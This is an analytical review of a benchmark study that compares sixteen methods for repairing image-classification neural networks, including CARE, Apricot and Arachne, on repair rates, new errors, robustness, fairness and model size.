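Researchers who propose a repair method usually test it on networks and data they chose themselves. A study by You and colleagues tested sixteen methods, including CARE, on the same five networks with the same data and measures. Causal repair has no benchmark, and this study is the closest thing to one so far.

### Why practitioners distrust repair results

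*Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 developers about how they test networks that keep changing. Three of the four researchers later worked on the comparison of repair methods, which cites the interviews for two reasons why companies do not adopt such methods. Practitioners lack confidence in the reported results because each method is tested on its own datasets with its own procedure, and some of these are nonstandard. They also fear that a repair aimed only at correct answers will damage robustness, fairness or behaviour that users rely on.

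A smaller study, *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (Zohra and Johnson, 2025), reports similar doubts among academic researchers. Its findings are preliminary because they come from four interviews. The participants doubted that one tool could test, debug and repair a network automatically. One argued that the more such a tool is designed to do, the more assumptions it makes, and the sooner one of them fails. The same person had once found that a model was especially bad at recognising names that sounded typical of a certain ethnic group. The remedy was to find extra datasets with many such names and retrain.

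### How test data can leak into a repair

The practitioners have good reason to distrust some published results. You et al. point out that some researchers used part of the test data for the repair itself, or used the test set where they should have used a separate validation set. In the first case, the network may score well because the repair used the test images or near copies of them. In the second, luck inflates the score. Suppose a network is 90% accurate, a repair produces 20 versions with the same true accuracy, and the researchers keep whichever scores best on 1,000 test images. If the versions' scores vary independently, the best will score about 91.8% on average, so the repair will appear to have raised accuracy by almost two points.

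*DeepRepair* (2020) is one of the two papers that You and colleagues single out. It applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five strengths each to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. For each kind, it used 1,000 of the network's failures, picked at random, to guide the repair and the rest to score it. The same photograph could therefore appear in both sets, once in light fog and once in heavy fog. A method that fine-tunes directly on the failures could learn the right label for that photograph. The DeepRepair method is less prone to this because it copies only the visual style of the failures onto ordinary training images and then fine-tunes on those.

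DeepRepair corrected between 35% and 80% of the remaining failures, depending on the network and the corruption. You et al. report much lower rates for most methods. The difference could come from the kinds of failures tested rather than from leakage. You et al. used ordinary images, whose errors have many unrelated causes, while all the failures in each DeepRepair test involved the same corruption.

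*DeepRepair* also reports that a repair guided by one kind of corruption helped against the others. This would be generalisation to new kinds of failure, but the style copying may not be the cause. The method includes AugMix, a general technique that trains on rotated, shifted and otherwise altered images, and on the strongest of the three networks, AugMix alone did about as well as the full method.

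### The test conditions

The study by You and colleagues groups the sixteen methods by what they change. Six are whole-model methods, which retrain or fine-tune all the weights. Two, including Fu and Li's REASSURE, are layer-level methods. Eight, including CARE and Arachne, are neuron-level methods, which look for faulty neurons or weights and change only those.

For each dataset, You and colleagues used four separate sets of images. The original network was trained on the training set, and repair methods that needed extra data took it from a repair set. The researchers used a validation set to choose which version of the repaired network to keep, and measured the results only on the test set. The separation was slightly weaker for ImageNet, where they used a network that someone else had already trained and took the validation images from its training data. They ran each method three times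 on each dataset.

Testing the 16 methods on five datasets produced 63 usable cases out of a possible 80. In ten of the other 17, the method was incompatible with the network or dataset. For example, REASSURE needs at least three consecutive fully connected layers. Two more cases failed for technical reasons, such as running out of memory. In the last five, the method ran but lowered accuracy by more than 10%, so You and colleagues left them out of the comparison.

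### Repair rates on new inputs

The table gives the averages that You and colleagues report.

| Methods | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Neuron-level | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Layer-level | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

Even the best group left about 85% of the errors uncorrected. Methods corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy in only 11 of the 63 cases, ten of which involved whole-model methods. The full results seem to contain a twelfth such case, also from a whole-model method, and their averages differ somewhat from those in the text, so the figures above are approximate.

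The changes in accuracy confirm that the reported repair rates are shares of the errors, although the printed formula divides by all test inputs. Apricot, a whole-model method, has a repair rate of about 74% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The original network was wrong on 2.1% of the test images. If the rate is a share of the errors, Apricot corrected 74% of that 2.1%, or 1.55% of all images. It also made 0.39% of images newly wrong, so accuracy should have risen by 1.16 percentage points. This matches the reported relative gain of 1.18% on an accuracy of 97.90%, which is also 1.16 points. The formula for the attack success rate has the same problem. On ImageNet the reported rates exceed 80%, although the original network classifies only 71.7% of the images correctly without an attack.

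The averages exclude five cases with a large loss of accuracy, all from whole-model methods, and so make that group look better than it is. Editable Training, which retrains a network with an objective meant to make later corrections easier, accounts for three of the five. Counting each case as a 10% loss changes the whole-model average from a gain of 0.17% to a loss of about 1.5%, which is worse than the neuron-level average. Whole-model methods repair the most when they work, but they are also the most likely to cause a large loss of accuracy.

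A low repair rate on the test set does not show whether a method failed to correct the errors in the data used for the repair, or corrected them but failed to generalise. You and colleagues do not report how many of those errors each method corrected. The critics' description fits the second kind of failure, in which a method might correct all the errors in the repair data but only 5% of those in the test set. GenMuNN, which makes random changes to suspicious weights, seems to have failed in the first way, since on four of the five datasets it corrected no test errors and caused no new ones.

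### New errors, robustness and fairness

Editable Training gives the clearest example of a high repair rate with little benefit. It corrected 36.49% of the errors, apparently on CIFAR10S, a version of CIFAR-10 that contains both colour and greyscale pictures. The original network was wrong on 34.5% of the test pictures, so the repair corrected about 12.6% of the whole test set. It also introduced errors on about 12.4%, so accuracy stayed at about 65.5%.

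Training a second network from scratch, without any repair method, would also correct some of the first network's errors and add others. The study by You and colleagues does not include such a baseline, so part of the repair rate of the retraining methods may be ordinary variation between networks. They note that Apricot and another whole-model method, HybridRepair, correct largely different errors. They suggest that the two address different kinds of fault, but ordinary variation could produce the same pattern.

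Methods that change the network less cause fewer new errors but also correct fewer old ones. DeepRepair and Arachne each had an average negative flip rate of 0.48%, compared with 4.05% for I-REPAIR, which uses gradients to find influential weights and then retrains them. One of the published figures for HybridRepair on CIFAR10S must be a mistake. Its negative flip rate is given as 34.27%, but its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, and it corrected too few errors to offset so many new ones.

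Three methods, VERE, GenMuNN and FSGMix, never lowered accuracy. VERE, which uses formal verification to choose its changes, worked on only one dataset, where it corrected 0.53% of the errors. GenMuNN changed almost nothing. The remaining method, FSGMix, fine-tunes the network on training images that it alters mildly, using the network's failures to decide how.

The effects on robustness varied widely. On MNIST, Apricot lowered the attack success rate by 70%, to 23%, but on a dataset of faces it raised the rate by 7%. INNER, which tries to make failing inputs produce normal features inside the network, raised the rate on MNIST to 99.7%. HUDD groups similar failures and retrains on examples of each group. It had some of the best accuracy gains, including about 5% on CIFAR10S, but it made the network less robust on every dataset. You et al. suspect that it overfitted to a few failures.

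Fairness changed less in most cases. You and colleagues measured it by the difference in the network's results between groups, grouping the faces by race and the CIFAR10S images by colour. INNER reduced this difference by 34% on the faces and 8% on CIFAR10S. 3M-DNN, a layer-level method that looks for the smallest change satisfying a specification, had the worst result, increasing the difference by 44%.

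You et al. also tried to limit the side effects by running the original and repaired networks together. The simplest version averages the two networks' confidence scores before choosing a label. In their detailed example, which applies Apricot to face images, such combinations reduced new errors, unfairness and vulnerability to attack while keeping accuracy fairly high. They acknowledge that this treats the side effects without removing their causes. Using it also means accepting that the repaired network cannot replace the original on its own.

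### The decline on larger networks

Repair rates fell sharply as the networks grew. Apricot corrected about 74% of the errors in the 8-layer network for MNIST but only 2.62% in the 69-layer network for CIFAR10S. On the 249-layer network for ImageNet, Apricot reduced accuracy by more than 10%. CARE's repair rates showed the same decline. The error counts in this table are calculated from each test set's size and the original accuracy.

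| Dataset | Layers | Original accuracy | Errors in the test set | CARE's repair rate | Errors CARE corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 8 | 97.90% | 105 | 13.97% | 15 |
| UTKFace (faces) | 11 | 90.33% | 191 | 12.39% | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 42 | 86.22% | 689 | 1.16% | 8 |
| CIFAR10S | 69 | 65.54% | 3,446 | 0.11% | 4 |
| ImageNet | 249 | 71.70% | 7,075 | 0.00% | 0 |

You et al. conclude that current methods suit small models better. But the five networks also differ in design, task and number of classes, so the study does not isolate the effect of size. An error on MNIST may be easier to correct than one on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

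Fine-tuning did not decline in the same way. On ImageNet, FSGMix raised accuracy slightly, and its accuracy and negative flip rate imply a repair rate of about 13%, compared with 0.34% for Arachne. You et al. therefore recommend fine-tuning for large models, though none of the networks they tested is large by the standards of current language models.

*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that correct mistakes in how a network is built and trained, such as a bad learning rate, and rely on retraining to set new weights. Here too, no existing tool did consistently well on larger and more complex models, and random search often beat the most advanced tool from software engineering. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did better than all of them.

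### CARE against gradients and retraining

You et al. used statistical tests to group methods that did not differ significantly from each other. For repair rate, the top group consists of Apricot, Editable Training and HUDD, all of which retrain the network. I-REPAIR, INNER and HybridRepair are in the second group. The third group includes CARE; Arachne, which ranks weights partly by their gradients; and FSGMix and DeepRepair, which fine-tune the whole network.

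The results for CIFAR-10 show what the differences mean for one network. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the other figures.

| Method | How it works | Repair rate | Negative flip rate | Accuracy (86.22% before) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | Ranks neurons by intervention | 1.2% | ≈ 0.4% | 86.0% | 20 minutes |
| I-REPAIR | Ranks weights by gradient | 19.6% | 7.4% | ≈ 81.6% | 36 minutes |
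| INNER | Corrects internal features | 8.9% | 1.4% | 86.1% | 13 minutes |
| FSGMix | Fine-tunes on altered images | ≈ 0.3% | 0.01% | 86.3% | 13 minutes |
| Apricot | Retrains on subsets of the data | ≈ 37% | 5.4% | 85.9% | 227 hours |

CARE corrected more errors than FSGMix, both here and on the faces. I-REPAIR corrected far more than CARE but caused over twice as many new errors as it removed. Apricot corrected almost as many errors as it caused, but took nine days to run. CARE was also slow on ImageNet, where it ran for 65 hours without correcting any test errors, while Arachne took under 8 hours and HUDD about 12.

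Comparing CARE with Arachne is the most informative test of causal ranking, because both methods identify suspicious parts of the network and then search for new weights. They did not differ significantly in repair rate or negative flips. CARE preserved robustness and fairness better, while Arachne was faster and kept accuracy slightly higher. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, ranking by intervention clearly outperformed ranking by gradient on backdoors and safety violations, but not on ordinary errors.

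Differences in data do not explain why retraining did better. HUDD and I-REPAIR had extra images from the repair set, but You and colleagues list Apricot, Editable Training, CARE and Arachne among the methods that need only the training data and the network. Apricot and Editable Training, which are both retraining methods, still repaired significantly more than CARE on the networks they did not ruin.

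Most fixes carried over weakly even to new images from the same source, which supports the critics' claim of poor generalisation in its narrowest sense. The results do not support the idea that causal localisation solves the problem. However, CARE is the only causal method in the study, and its designers built it for backdoors and unfairness, where the errors share a cause. The misclassified images in an ordinary test set may have hundreds of different causes, so there may be no small group of neurons responsible for them all.

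You et al. excluded repairs of backdoors and unfair decisions because those need different measures of success. They tested only image classifiers, using images from the same source as the repair data. CARE's best published result, the removal of nearly all backdoor attacks, has therefore not been compared with other methods under uniform conditions. Neither has any causal repair in a new domain or in a language model.
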